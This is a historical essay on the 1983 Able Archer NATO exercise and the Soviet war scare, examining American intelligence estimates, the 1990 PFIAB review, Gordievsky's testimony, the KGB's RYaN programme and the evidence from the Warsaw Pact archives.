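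An American alert at that moment would have been hard for a Soviet observer to interpret. Crews at Ramstein and other bases were already rehearsing how to prepare aircraft for combat. The PFIAB heard that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic-looking dummy warheads. British officials had called Able Archer entirely a command-post exercise, but these drills moved real aircraft alongside it. If Minter had added live weapons, Soviet intelligence might have seen NATO arming for real during a simulated approach to nuclear war, and Soviet commanders could have raised their own alert level in response. Perroots later asked what might have happened "if we had begun a precautionary generation of forces".

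Perroots's advice more likely prevented an escalation than ended the Soviet alert. American analysts knew by 10 November that the alert was due to last only one more day, which suggests that Soviet commanders had tied it to the exercise from the start. Jones and colleagues suggest that the advice may have ended the war scare, but that probably gives it too much credit.

The PFIAB called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", and Perroots did not disagree. He wrote that if he had known in early November what he learned later, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given". The report of 2 December could have persuaded him to recommend an alert. Knowing that the other side is preparing nuclear weapons may make a commander more dangerous if he does not also know that it is doing so out of fear. Two intelligence officials who answered Perroots's memorandum in 1989 saw the same problem.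 Their reply, printed by the State Department, recorded his worry that another officer, even with better intelligence, might recommend an alert with serious consequences unless Washington could quickly tell him what it thought the Soviets intended.

Histories of Able Archer often say that its planners wanted Reagan, Bush, Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to take part, and that McFarlane kept the most senior of them out because he worried about how Moscow would react. General Richard Stilwell, the deputy under secretary of defence for policy, did press for "higher level players" in Washington when he reviewed a nuclear-release drill held in March 1983, according to Jones. But McFarlane told the PFIAB that he did not remember hearing about Able Archer while he worked at the White House. He may have forgotten, but his statement makes it hard to rely on the story that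 he scaled the exercise down to avoid alarming Moscow. Reagan left on 8 November for a public tour of Asia, which would have been odd timing if he were planning a first strike that week.

Perroots said he was "on a soapbox" about the exercise for the next six months. He suggested moving it away from 7 November, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution, because the holiday would always offer an innocent explanation for a Soviet pause in flying. From 1985 he directed the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, and he wrote his memorandum as he retired in January 1989. The memorandum's status is still in dispute. The State Department removed it from its published volume after an appeals court ruled in 2024 that the CIA could refuse to release it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*. The Archive knows of no earlier case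 in which the department withdrew documents already published in the series.

### Why the warning system stayed quiet

American warning staffs kept lists of things an enemy would have to do before a war, and they raised the warning level as evidence of those things came in. This system hardly reacted in November 1983, partly because of a Soviet holiday. The Soviet alert began on a Wednesday night, and there was no flying on Thursday or Friday. Then came the weekend and, on Monday, the anniversary of the October Revolution. Each day without flying looked normal, so the stand-down had lasted nearly a week before anyone treated it as a warning.

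The American centre at Börfink in West Germany pieced together intelligence for commanders in Europe, but because of secrecy it did not receive electronic reports from the most sensitive intercepts. Perroots corrected this afterwards.

The PFIAB found that when analysts knew some Soviet units had gone on alert but had no evidence about others, they assumed the others had not. It considered this a fault. The assumption mattered later because the main argument against a real Soviet fear was that so few units had gone on alert. That argument is weaker if other units did so unobserved. Perroots made the same complaint. He had repeatedly heard colleagues insist that they would have seen more if the alert had been real, and he thought they might be "whistling through the graveyard".

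Offices that did not work on warning also had useful information. Double agents had revealed that Warsaw Pact intelligence services were changing their targets in response to their leaders' fears, but nobody connected this with the list of indicators. The FBI had noticed Czechoslovak spies in the United States looking much harder for signs of war in 1983 and 1984, but intelligence community analysts did not use that either. The FBI also told the board that American agencies had used double agents to pass the Soviets material that they could have read as a sign that the United States intended to strike preemptively. Some of the evidence that frightened Moscow may therefore have come from American deception, though the board did not trace whether anyone in Moscow acted on it.

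### The first judgments and the British warning

On 14 November, three days after Able Archer ended, the Defense Department and the CIA completed a joint comparison of American and Soviet nuclear forces. They had been preparing it for months, so it was not a response to the exercise. In the passages Jones quotes, they wrote that they did "not know what would convince" the Soviets that an American strike was imminent. They also admitted that they had implicitly assumed Soviet assessments were similar to their own, a habit analysts call mirror-imaging.

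CIA analysts assessed Soviet fear of war in a paper of late December. They had several reports of it. One Western visitor had found "an obsessive fear of war", and another had heard that Andropov sent party organisations a letter in October declaring the fatherland truly in danger. But the analysts concluded that Moscow did not expect a military confrontation soon and was playing up the danger to stop the missile deployments and divide NATO. They thought the Soviets' real worry was that the balance of power might shift against them in five to ten years. Matlock reached much the same view in a memorandum of January 1984.

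By March 1984 British officials were sure that something was wrong, partly because of what Gordievsky was telling them. Their ambassador in Washington, Oliver Wright, raised the matter with Lawrence Eagleburger, the State Department's third-ranking official, but the discussion went badly. An officer from the department's intelligence bureau told the PFIAB about giving Eagleburger a sceptical briefing meant to "discourage the British". Wright apparently did not fully understand the events, and the aide who knew most about them was out of the country. Some Americans suspected that the Foreign Office was using the story to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missiles.

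Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian, gives a less political reason for the cool reception. Reports of the Soviet intelligence alert were fragmentary and reached Washington mainly through Britain. The Americans also already had an opinion on the question the reports raised. But in May the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau reminded Shultz that the agencies had begun their detailed review of recent Soviet moves in response to British concerns.

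### The May estimate

The review produced a Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE), a judgment on a single question that the US intelligence agencies agreed at short notice. Fritz Ermarth, the national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, was its principal author. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (18 May 1984), the analysts wrote that they "strongly" believed Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation" with the United States. They described Soviet talk of war as propaganda, aimed mainly at discrediting American policy and mobilising peace movements.

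The analysts considered several other explanations. The Soviets might have been reacting to American exercises and rearmament, or getting the West used to high levels of activity so that it would miss preparations for a real attack. Chernenko might have been too weak to control his generals. The analysts rejected the idea of a hidden attack because the Soviets could not have concealed the necessary supplies and troop movements, and they saw no sign that the military or any faction was dictating policy.

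The American analysts' best argument that Soviet leaders did not really fear an attack was that they had seen no general mobilisation. A state that expects a nuclear attack should bring all its forces to readiness. "By confining heightened readiness to selected air units", the analysts wrote, Moscow had clearly revealed that it did not think a NATO attack was possible at that time.

This argument is strong for long-range bombers and submarines, but not for missiles in silos. The PFIAB later reported that about 95 per cent of the Soviet silo missiles could be launched within minutes even in normal times. Frightened leaders had little need to ready them further, so the lack of visible preparation is not evidence about whether they feared an attack. By contrast, no Soviet bombers stood on runway alert, and normally only 15 to 18 per cent of the ballistic-missile submarines were on patrol or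 on their way there. Anyone who expected a first strike had good reason to disperse both, but the two officials who answered Perroots in 1989 wrote that no other Soviet strategic forces had adopted the air units' posture.

Soviet leaders might have held back because visibly dispersing their forces could have provoked the attack they feared. Some intelligence officials told the PFIAB years later that the West might have been watching a careful attempt to gain some readiness without raising tension. The board complained that analysts in 1984 had never specified what such a precaution would look like. This omission made it easy to treat a limited alert as proof that Soviet leaders were not afraid.

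The analysts also pointed to Soviet caution elsewhere. When a Soviet submarine broke down off the American coast in November 1983, Moscow withdrew the vessel from Cuba after emergency repairs. Moscow also told its ships to keep away from American ones in the eastern Mediterranean, and took no action when a Soviet tanker hit a mine off Nicaragua the following March. This shows that Soviet leaders did not want a fight, but not that they felt safe, since a government that feared an attack would also have avoided giving its enemy a pretext.

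The analysts added that the Soviets had shown no fear of an American attack in private diplomatic exchanges over the previous six months. Jones considers this false and cites Andropov's warning to Harriman about miscalculation, but that warning came in June 1983, well before the six months began. Jones also cites two sources who spoke to Matlock, one of whom described Soviet officials as "literally obsessed by fear of war". The analysts knew of reports like these. They believed that the propaganda had spread through the Soviet bureaucracy and reached the West again through people who had absorbed it.

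The analysts' last main argument was that each Soviet action had an adequate purpose of its own. The Soviet military planned its big exercises months or years ahead, so a large naval exercise in the spring of 1984 need not have been a response to American behaviour. This argument explains scheduled exercises better than it explains the November air alert, which began just before NATO's Able Archer exercise and ended with it. The analysts called the Soviet reaction to Able Archer a "counterexercise" and conceded that it was "somewhat greater than usual". If the alert was propaganda meant to frighten West European voters, it is also hard to see why commanders had orders to disguise it as routine training.

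The body of the estimate is more cautious than its opening. The analysts gave a "very low probability" that the top leaders were seriously worried about an imminent nuclear war, but they thought it "quite possible" that the campaign had spread anxiety throughout the military and the security services. They wrote that a genuine fear might have arisen because Soviet officers valued surprise, striking first and hiding an attack behind an exercise, and projected this doctrine onto the United States.

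At the end the analysts listed three things they had inadequate information about: what Soviet leaders were thinking, how Kremlin politics affected military operations, and how the Soviets interpreted American exercises and reconnaissance. Nobody had yet compared the two sides' movements in detail to see which Soviet actions followed which American ones. The analysts declared themselves "confident" even though they lacked most of the information needed to judge whether Able Archer had frightened Moscow.

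According to Jones, the State Department removed every reference to Able Archer and the Soviet reaction from the estimate before passing it to NATO governments, although NATO's own headquarters had run the exercise and the British had prompted the inquiry. The editing was careless, and the allied version still referred to three sources of uncertainty but listed only two.

### The August estimate

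In June McFarlane asked for another estimate that would consider competing hypotheses about what the Soviets might do over the next six months. Casey had just sent Reagan his list of worrying indicators, and some officials on the National Intelligence Council, which prepared the estimates, were upset that he had bypassed the judgment they had agreed on in May. The new estimate, "Soviet Policy Toward the United States in 1984", was ready in August. The analysts concentrated on whether Moscow would try to influence the American election in November, and they repeated the May conclusion about the war scare almost word for word.

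By then the analysts also had to explain large exercises, irregular troop rotation, missing army trucks at harvest time, newly deployed weapons and tighter internal security, all of which the PFIAB lists. The analysts acknowledged these events but judged them to be "in line with long-evolving plans and patterns". They wrongly attributed the appearance of high-level Warsaw Pact command posts to a one-time exercise; the posts were still operating long after it had finished.

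Intelligence analysts were also confident that they would notice the supply and economic preparations that Soviet doctrine required before a war. Elsewhere in the same estimate, they wrote that American warning methods were designed to detect a war one or two months away, and that they had less confidence in longer-range warning. The national intelligence officer for warning thought the draft was too categorical, but the rules did not allow him to comment in the estimate itself. He objected in a separate memorandum, so the estimate's readers saw no sign of his disagreement.

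### The board's review in 1990

The PFIAB took up the matter largely because of Perroots's memorandum. Anne Armstrong chaired the board, and Jones and colleagues name Nina Stewart as the principal author of its report. The board read documents, interviewed officials, and compared six years of estimates to see how the agencies' opinion had changed. It had access to Gordievsky's full debriefing and to later reports about RYaN, the KGB-led project begun in 1981 to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack.

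The board concluded that Soviet leaders had come to believe that the United States was seeking military superiority and that an American first strike was becoming more likely. It wrote that in 1983 the United States "may have" inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". That is now the report's best-known line, though writers often leave out the "may have".

The PFIAB was more careful about Able Archer, and it explained why the depth of Soviet worry was hard to gauge. At least some Soviet forces seemed to be preparing to preempt or counterattack a NATO strike, but American intelligence had found no large-scale Warsaw Pact preparations. The board suggested that this mixed reaction might reflect mixed feelings in Moscow, where people did not know what the Americans intended. That seems more plausible than the whole leadership being either terrified or pretending.

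Its criticism of the analysts was mostly about method. It said they had defended a strong conclusion by "explaining away facts inconsistent with it". Analysts who find a separate innocent explanation for each odd event never weigh the pattern as evidence. The harvest trucks might have stayed in barracks for one reason and the troop rotation might have been delayed for another, but the more such explanations an analyst needs, the less likely it is that they are all true.

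The board wanted analysts to set out each major possibility in full and weigh it by both its probability and the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Considering the harm can reverse a decision. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts thought there was an 80 per cent chance that Soviet fear was propaganda and a 20 per cent chance that it was real, and that the president had to decide whether to hold a provocative exercise. If he considered only the likelier explanation, he would hold it. But if provoking a frightened opponent would do more than four times as much harm as needlessly cancelling the exercise, he should cancel. Because the provocation could lead to nuclear war, the ratio could be far higher than four.

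One objection to this reasoning is that a government that always yielded to a small chance of real fear would give its rivals an excellent reason to fake it. The analysts suspected Moscow of doing exactly that. This objection is more serious if the secret evidence could have been planted. In a July 1985 estimate, analysts strongly doubted that the Soviets had meant their secret intelligence directives to reach the West, because Moscow could not have controlled when such leaks arrived or what they contained.

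The agencies did not settle on one view afterwards. In December 1987 analysts wrote that some Soviet leaders might have become more concerned, but that the top leaders on the whole had not seen a surprise peacetime attack as a serious prospect. In a different estimate two months later, analysts accepted that RYaN had grown out of "high-level political concern", but only in a tightly restricted annex. Policymakers who read the version without the annex would not have known that the agencies had partly changed their minds. By the end of 1988 the older doubts had reappeared in a more widely distributed estimate.

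The board's case has weak points. It admitted that its confidence came partly from information nobody had in 1984. It did not match American military movements with Soviet ones, so it left open the same gap the analysts had listed in May 1984. It also relied on some evidence that is hard to assess, such as a recent report that many Soviet officials under Andropov had discussed a desperate preemptive strike to "level the playing field". The board was right that the analysts had no basis for so much certainty, but it did less to show that the opposite conclusion was true, and it called its own account only a "plausible interpretation".

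### Ermarth's defence

By the time Perroots complained, Ermarth had become chairman of the National Intelligence Council and had to pass a criticism of his own estimate to the head of the CIA. In his covering note, he acknowledged having judged in 1984 that Moscow was very unhappy with Reagan's policies but was not preparing for a military confrontation, and added that "the failing here was not grave". In the commentary he enclosed, the two officials treated the 1984 and 1988 estimates as having reached the same broad conclusions. This puzzled the PFIAB, because the 1984 estimate had dismissed the war scare and the 1988 estimate had accepted much of it. The officials also credited the 1984 analysts with having taken account of the deaths of three Soviet leaders, although one of them, Chernenko, was still alive when the analysts wrote.

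The commentary included a serious alternative to both fear and propaganda, which was that Andropov may have exaggerated the foreign threat in return for the generals' support. He had needed that support to become leader, and as head of the KGB he was well placed to exaggerate the threat. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet measures mainly reflected this instability at the top. If so, many officers could have been sincerely frightened by a danger that Andropov had inflated.

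Ermarth's main defence, then and in later years, was that his analysts had known what Soviet preparations for war would look like. The United States had obtained a good deal of Soviet military planning material, and he argued, in a passage quoted by War on the Rocks, that this let analysts "judge confidently the difference" between preparations for a real confrontation and mere noise. This answers the suspicion that they had missed a Soviet plan to start a war. It is less useful for judging whether they missed a hurried defensive alert, because people who feared being hit first might not follow the plan for a war they had chosen.

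Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence in 1983 and 1984, came to take the Soviet fear more seriously. He later said, in a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, that he didn't believe the Soviets were "crying wolf". In his view, Soviet leaders may not have thought NATO was about to strike that month, but they apparently saw great danger in the situation. The Archive reported that Ermarth still stood by his original analysis.

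In May 1984 Ermarth had less evidence than his later critics, because he did not have Gordievsky's full account or the later reports on RYaN. But according to the PFIAB, the agencies knew by 1984 at the latest that the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence had told senior subordinates they must work to prevent an American surprise attack, that KGB and Czechoslovak intelligence officers abroad had orders to look for preparations for war, and that Soviet missile submarines had been put on shorter readiness times. Analysts who did not know how the Soviets interpreted NATO's exercises should also have been less sure that one of those exercises had caused no alarm.

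Gates and Ermarth also disagree less than they seem to. Ermarth denied that Soviet leaders thought war was imminent, and Gates allowed that they might not have. The PFIAB's broader finding was that Soviet leaders saw a growing chance of an American first strike, which they could have believed without expecting one immediately. The the remaining dispute is over how seriously the few men who could have ordered a nuclear launch took the possibility during Able Archer itself, and American files contain very little about what those men said to each other. The board, which had interviewed only Americans and Britons, recommended using the opening of Eastern Europe to interview past and present Soviet officials about the war scare.

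## A defector's testimony and the Warsaw Pact archives

From 1990 onwards, journalists, a Pentagon contractor and a television company interviewed former Soviet officers, and several Warsaw Pact countries opened their archives. Historians still disagree about whether the fear was real, partly because they are often discussing different fears. Soviet leaders could have feared an American first strike in the coming years without suspecting that the Able Archer 83 exercise hid an attack, and some of them could have worried that it did without preparing to strike first. Popular accounts tend to claim that the Soviets feared a first strike, suspected the exercise and prepared to preempt it, and most of these accounts go back to one defector's testimony.

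### What Gordievsky reported

Early in 1983, Moscow sent the head of the KGB's London station a "strictly personal" telegram with a permanent assignment to watch for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear missile attack. Oleg Gordievsky, who worked at the station and was secretly working for the British, carried the telegram out of the embassy in his pocket and gave it to his British contact, according to CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky, the Greatest Spy You've Never Heard Of*, an extract from Ben Macintyre's biography. The telegram was the working brief for RYaN, whose name abbreviates the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

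*Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's 2014 collection of translated East German and Soviet intelligence papers, quotes Gordievsky's view that the assignment had created a vicious circle. Moscow required its officers abroad to report alarming signs "even if they themselves were skeptical of it", and their superiors became "duly alarmed by what they reported and demanded more". This could happen without anyone lying. Moscow could not easily tell whether an officer believed in a sign or had reported it because his orders required it, and two stations obeying the same order would seem to confirm each other.

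Two telegrams from November 1983 matter most. On 5 November, Moscow answered a request from the London station with information about how the United States and its allies might use British territory to prepare an attack (quoted by the National Security Archive). *Able Archer* (Fraise et al., 2023), an assessment written for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that Moscow assumed perhaps seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary decision and the order to strike. On 8 or 9 November (he could not remember which), Gordievsky saw an urgent "flash" telegram reporting an alert at American bases. There was no such alert, though the bases had tightened security after the bombing in Beirut. He recalled that Moscow implied several possible explanations, one of which was that the countdown to a first strike had begun.

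Nobody has produced a copy of the flash telegram. Miles found none in the archives he used and adds that KGB officers who were then at the Washington embassy do not remember one. Their memories are weak evidence against it, because Gordievsky had written that the telegrams went to stations in Western Europe. Miles prefers the historian Mark Kramer's suggestion that KGB sources passed on rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misread the result. This is plausible and fits Gordievsky's own description of a system full of reports that their senders doubted. But even if the telegram existed exactly as he remembered it, it would show only what KGB headquarters wanted its officers to check, not what Andropov believed.

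The British took Gordievsky seriously. In April 1984 Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, told her ministers to consider how to remove the danger that the Soviet Union would overreact "by miscalculating Western intentions". She also wanted urgent advice on raising the matter with the Americans. Jones quotes these instructions in *War Scare*, his exchange with Barrass. Barrass replies that British concern also came from intercepted signals and unease about Reagan's tough line.

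The British gave Washington some of Gordievsky's reporting, but they shared it systematically only after he had defected in 1985 and the Americans had promised them similar access to defectors in the United States. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles 2021), the War on the Rocks reply to Jones and Hoffman, quotes McFarlane's response to intelligence officials who asked about this in 1988. He recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways that should not bother Americans or faking fear to intimidate them. McFarlane also doubted that Gordievsky had influenced the president much. His recollection fits poorly with Reagan's diary entry of 18 November 1983, which shows that Soviet paranoia did bother the president and that he wanted to do something about it.

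### How the story grew

The public first heard about the exercise in 1988, in the last chapter of *The Storm Birds*, a book about Soviet defectors by the journalist Gordon Brook-Shepherd. He wrote, without citing sources, that the Kremlin had "pressed what came close to a panic button". Gordievsky gave his own account in 1990, in a history of the KGB that he wrote with the British historian Christopher Andrew, and repeated it in a volume of documents and in his 1995 autobiography. Miles points out that these are all versions of one man's recollection. The published documents confirm that RYaN existed, but none of them connects it to Able Archer. When Benjamin Fischer wrote his study for the CIA in 1997, he had to rely on Gordievsky's books for Moscow's reaction, and he warned readers of this. Later writers could cite both Fischer and Gordievsky and appear to have two sources.

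Later accounts dropped the qualifications. Gordievsky had described one of several possible explanations in a telegram between intelligence officers. Kaplan wrote in Slate (*Apocalypse Averted*, 2021) that top Soviet leaders thought the war game was real. He was responding to newly released American papers about the Soviet air alert, not just repeating Gordievsky, but an alert at airfields in Germany and Poland is not direct evidence of what anyone in the Kremlin thought. In the German television series *Deutschland 83*, an East German spy prevents a Soviet preemptive strike. Gordievsky himself could be more restrained. Macintyre calls the exercise a "terrifying Mexican standoff", but he also writes that Gordievsky described it as a sign of growing paranoia, though "not a cause of urgent concern".

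Sergei Akhromeyev, deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1983 and later its chief, called Gordievsky's claims "self-serving falsifications". He argued that the General Staff would never have briefed a KGB man bound for an embassy in the West. That is a good reason to doubt Gordievsky on military plans, but not on the orders the KGB sent to its own stations, which he was in a position to know. Documents from Ukraine, East Germany, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia have since supported much of his account of those orders. He had to guess at the state of mind behind them.

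### How RYaN was supposed to work

According to Schaefer and colleagues, the project began in 1979, when the KGB's research institute was told to develop new ways to get early warning of a first strike. In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed conference of its officers, attended by Brezhnev, that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". The National Security Archive published the text from the KGB archive in Ukraine, confirming Gordievsky's account of the speech. But Andropov did not use the name RYaN in it, and Fischer notes that the conference also covered terrorism, the economy and the construction industry. The officers were to prevent surprises of every kind, of which a nuclear attack was the worst.

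The planners assumed that a government about to start a nuclear war would first have to make many preparations, and that a spy could see some of them from the street. Officers abroad would watch for listed signs and report at least every two weeks. Moscow would compare the reports with what was normal in peacetime, and a computer would eventually analyze them together, fast enough for Soviet leaders to act before the missiles were launched. The February 1983 instructions listed seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones, some of them due by June or September. The tasks included finding out where Western leaders would shelter and how much blood the blood banks held.

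The signs fell into five areas. Most of the examples below come from the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), a catalogue that Moscow shared with the East German secret police, the Stasi. The examples for the last three areas come from Miles.

| Area | Signs of a coming attack |
|---|---|
| Political | Former presidents arrive in Washington; official cars fill the White House car park; officials leave dinners or balls at the same moment |
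| Military | Nuclear weapons leave their stores; commanders cancel leave; missile submarines put to sea from Holy Loch in Britain |
| Intelligence | More Western agents enter Warsaw Pact countries; Western embassies destroy papers in bulk |
| Civil defence | Officials inspect fallout shelters; hospitals hold big blood drives; museums close and move their treasures |
| Economic | Large sums move to Swiss banks; farmers slaughter livestock in great numbers |

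Fischer thinks some of these signs dated from a time when states needed weeks to mobilise, and reflected how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared for war. About a third of American strategic forces were always on alert and could have fired without preparations such as slaughtering cattle. Jones finds the full catalogue more sensible than the extracts Gordievsky published. He notes that the KGB had identified the two aircraft from which an American president would have run a nuclear war.

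Two of the KGB's entries conflict on whether an officer should have reported Able Archer. One covers unusual activity at NATO headquarters only when it is "not in a context of implementing large command staff exercises", so an officer following it would have ignored Able Archer. Under another, officers were to watch for units held at higher readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises", and an officer following that entry would have reported it.

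Combining the signs was harder than collecting them. If, for example, a list had 292 signs and each had a one-in-twenty chance of appearing for innocent reasons in any fortnight, about fifteen would appear in an ordinary fortnight. An analyst who saw twenty would have to judge whether that was alarming. Several signs could also share one cause, since a terrorist bombing can lead to extra guards, cancelled leave and late-night meetings. Fischer found no indication that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the signs, weighted them numerically or decided how many would amount to a warning.

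The list reached its final length of 292 signs only in 1986. That May, the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) went to the minister and the KGB. By then, East German spies could cover 226 of the signs, or 77 per cent, "though to varying degree".

### RYaN in November 1983

Miles's main finding is that little of this existed at the time of the exercise. He used interviews and the records of the Stasi, the East German army and ruling party, the Czechoslovak foreign ministry and military intelligence, the KGB in Ukraine, and the Soviet Communist Party. He concluded that RYaN was still a research and development project in November 1983. The KGB ran it from a research institute, and until early 1985 its officials usually called it a "problem" to solve rather than an operation. About a month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head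 of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Markus Wolf, the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, considered RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

Torigian (2021), reviewing the study in *Article Review 1024*, calls it a major contribution and accepts that nobody trusted RYaN in 1983. The finding weakens the American board's account, in which RYaN's reports drove Soviet leaders towards panic, and contradicts the picture of a Moscow computer counting down to war.

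The scheme also relied on KGB officers abroad. Kryuchkov told Wolf that October that some of them already had "a few assignments" and were reporting on them every two weeks, which matches the telegram Gordievsky had smuggled out in the spring. The vicious circle Gordievsky described needed spies, telegrams and anxious superiors, and it could have run without a computer. Miles shows that Soviet leaders had no reliable warning machine, but this does not rule out alarming reports. An unfinished system with no agreed way of discounting false signs might have been more misleading than a finished one. No RYaN report from November 1983 has come to light, so it is impossible to know what the stations sent.

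The project grew after the exercise. In July 1984 the KGB created a new division for it with 300 posts, but had filled only fifty of them and struggled to find qualified people. The next month Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, recorded several days of talks about method and warned that the services must keep asking whether events "actually constitute a crisis". Either a frightened leadership or an ordinary bureaucracy with a powerful patron might have ordered this expansion. The reports continued after the fear had passed. The KGB (1988) told its allies that Western activity that May had been "essentially of ordinary character", and it was still sending such summaries in April 1989.

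### Fear of a future first strike

The evidence that Soviet leaders feared what America might do in the coming years is strong, and much of it comes from Miles himself. Soviet military leaders had lived through the German surprise attack of June 1941. They faced accurate new American missiles that could destroy Soviet silos and command posts, as well as Reagan's planned missile shield. Miles writes that American programmes appeared, "with good reason", to be meant for fighting and winning a nuclear war. In October 1983 Ustinov told the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers that the Pershing II and cruise missiles were part of a strategy "to conduct a nuclear first strike". He was speaking to allies in a closed meeting, so he was not trying to frighten West European voters.

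Andropov's views are less clear. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, that the United States was preparing for war "but it is not willing to start a war". He said the Americans "are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them", but wanted enough superiority to put the Soviet Union in check and then declare checkmate without fighting. Miles takes this to mean that Andropov trusted Washington to understand the risks. The National Security Archive calls the same remark ominous because Andropov added "Maybe I am wrong", which Miles omits from his quotation.

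Miles has the better reading of the remark as a whole. Andropov described a rival that wanted to dictate terms, which expresses a fear of blackmail more than of attack. The two fears are connected, because superiority can only intimidate a government that thinks its rival might use it. By January 1983 Andropov was telling Warsaw Pact leaders that it was difficult to distinguish blackmail from "a genuine readiness to take the final step". That same month he also expressed a fear of accidents, telling a West German politician that he worried about a drunken American sergeant at the nuclear button.

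Andropov's colleagues seem to have been calmer. At a Politburo meeting in May 1983, Gromyko said that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason, and that their allies would oppose a first strike. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders had never expected an American Pearl Harbor. He also thought Andropov was probably the only general secretary of his time who believed an attack could come at any moment. Each side in the debate quotes only the statement that supports its view, but the two are compatible. Together they suggest that Andropov feared an attack more than anyone else in the leadership.

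Soviet officials manufactured some of the public alarm. "We scared our own people", said Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, a senior foreign policy aide in the Kremlin. Rumour exaggerated it. The Archive thinks it has found the papers behind the rumoured letter of October 1983 that declared the fatherland in danger, and they deal with border security, surveillance and wayward artists. But propaganda cannot account for what Andropov and Ustinov said in secret. A KGB chief who tells his officers to guard against surprise may simply be doing his job, and a defence minister has reasons to make the enemy look dangerous. Those motives probably inflated the fear, but it is hard to believe that they created it.

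### Worry during the exercise

The air alert is still the best evidence of Soviet worry during the week of Able Archer. Soviet witnesses have said that missile forces went on alert too. Viktor Yesin, who worked on SS-20 missiles at the headquarters of the Strategic Rocket Forces, recalled that his and other nuclear units went on "combat alert" and received news of the exercise every six or eight hours. He was fairly confident that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, was in the armed forces' protected command post at the climax of the exercise. Fraise mentions reports that crews camouflaged and dispersed 75 mobile missiles. If those reports are right, the alert went well beyond the "selected air units" on which American analysts based their judgment in May 1984.

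Miles replies that the missile sites never came near the level of readiness needed for war. He cites an officer whose colleagues in the launch bunkers were told that the 7 November holiday, not NATO's exercise, made an attack more likely. The holiday may explain some of the alert, but this hardly shows that commanders felt safe.

Miles also argues that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, just as the NATO scenario turned nuclear and the danger of a disguised attack should have been greatest. This argument would be strong if the date were certain, but the American intelligence digest of 10 November described the air alert as still in force.

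Miles quotes Yesin as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not preparing a nuclear strike, but omits the end of the sentence. The Archive prints the rest, in which Yesin adds that "we couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a real strike. He was describing precautions against something he thought unlikely. Yesin, who had served in Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis, also said that the tension in 1983 was lower.

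Other officers mostly agree with him. Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, vividly remembered "frightening situations" in 1983 but said his colleagues never felt an immediate threat. He thought the KGB might have exaggerated because it did not understand military affairs. Gelii Batenin, also of the General Staff, remembered no tenser time since 1962, yet did not fear imminent war. He was confident because the Soviets listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear-release network and believed they would recognise a real order. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the party's Central Committee staff, was more alarmed. His department considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and put someone on duty every night.

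These men spoke between seven and twenty-four years after the events, and Fraise suggests that soldiers may not like to admit having been afraid. But several of them freely described the tension of the period while denying that they had expected an attack. That makes it less likely that they were all too embarrassed to admit they had feared one.

Rainer Rupp, who spied for East Germany inside NATO headquarters in Brussels, is a less consistent witness. His account grew stronger over time, as Gordievsky's did when other people retold it. Rupp reported that the alliance was not preparing for war, and Barrass used an interview with him as evidence that there was no panic in Moscow. Jones points out that in the same interview Rupp recalled being told that "the Russians are really scared", and that by 2015 he described the Soviets as "completely convinced" that the exercise was cover for a strike.

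Miles's documents from Eastern Europe are calm in tone. The East German defence minister told his party leader that the exercise would unfold as in earlier years, and Czechoslovak military intelligence gave Able Archer little more than a page. But the minister wrote in September, before the Soviet alert, and the Czechoslovak report dates from 1984, when everyone knew that nothing had happened. Miles also quotes an East German assessment that NATO's rehearsal of nuclear war did not reflect how NATO saw the real world. The assessment's title mentions only a related exercise, Wintex/Cimex 83, but Miles says that it covers Able Archer too. These papers show that Warsaw Pact armies understood what NATO was practising. They are weaker evidence of the mood of the Soviet high command in the second week of November, which Moscow may not have disclosed to its allies.

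The lack of references to Able Archer in Moscow's own records is stronger evidence. The Politburo met on 15 and 24 November but is not known to have discussed the exercise at either meeting. Miles lists more than twenty Russian memoirs and histories that never mention it. Kryuchkov later named the shooting down of the Korean airliner as the most dangerous moment of the decade. Georgii Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, twice said that the exercise had never come to his attention.

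The silence may be partly due to the exercise's name. Akhromeyev told an American journalist in 1990 that he did not remember "Able Archer 83". He did remember Autumn Forge, the series that included it, and called the series one of the most dangerous exercises NATO held. A confidential General Staff journal discussed both exercises in February 1984 and repeated Ustinov's complaint that such manoeuvres were becoming hard to tell from real deployments. In one passage the writer attributed the difficulty to "Western military observers", which the Archive suspects was a polite way of criticising his own side. Still, a general who had expected nuclear war during one week in November would presumably remember that week, even if he did not recognise the exercise's name.

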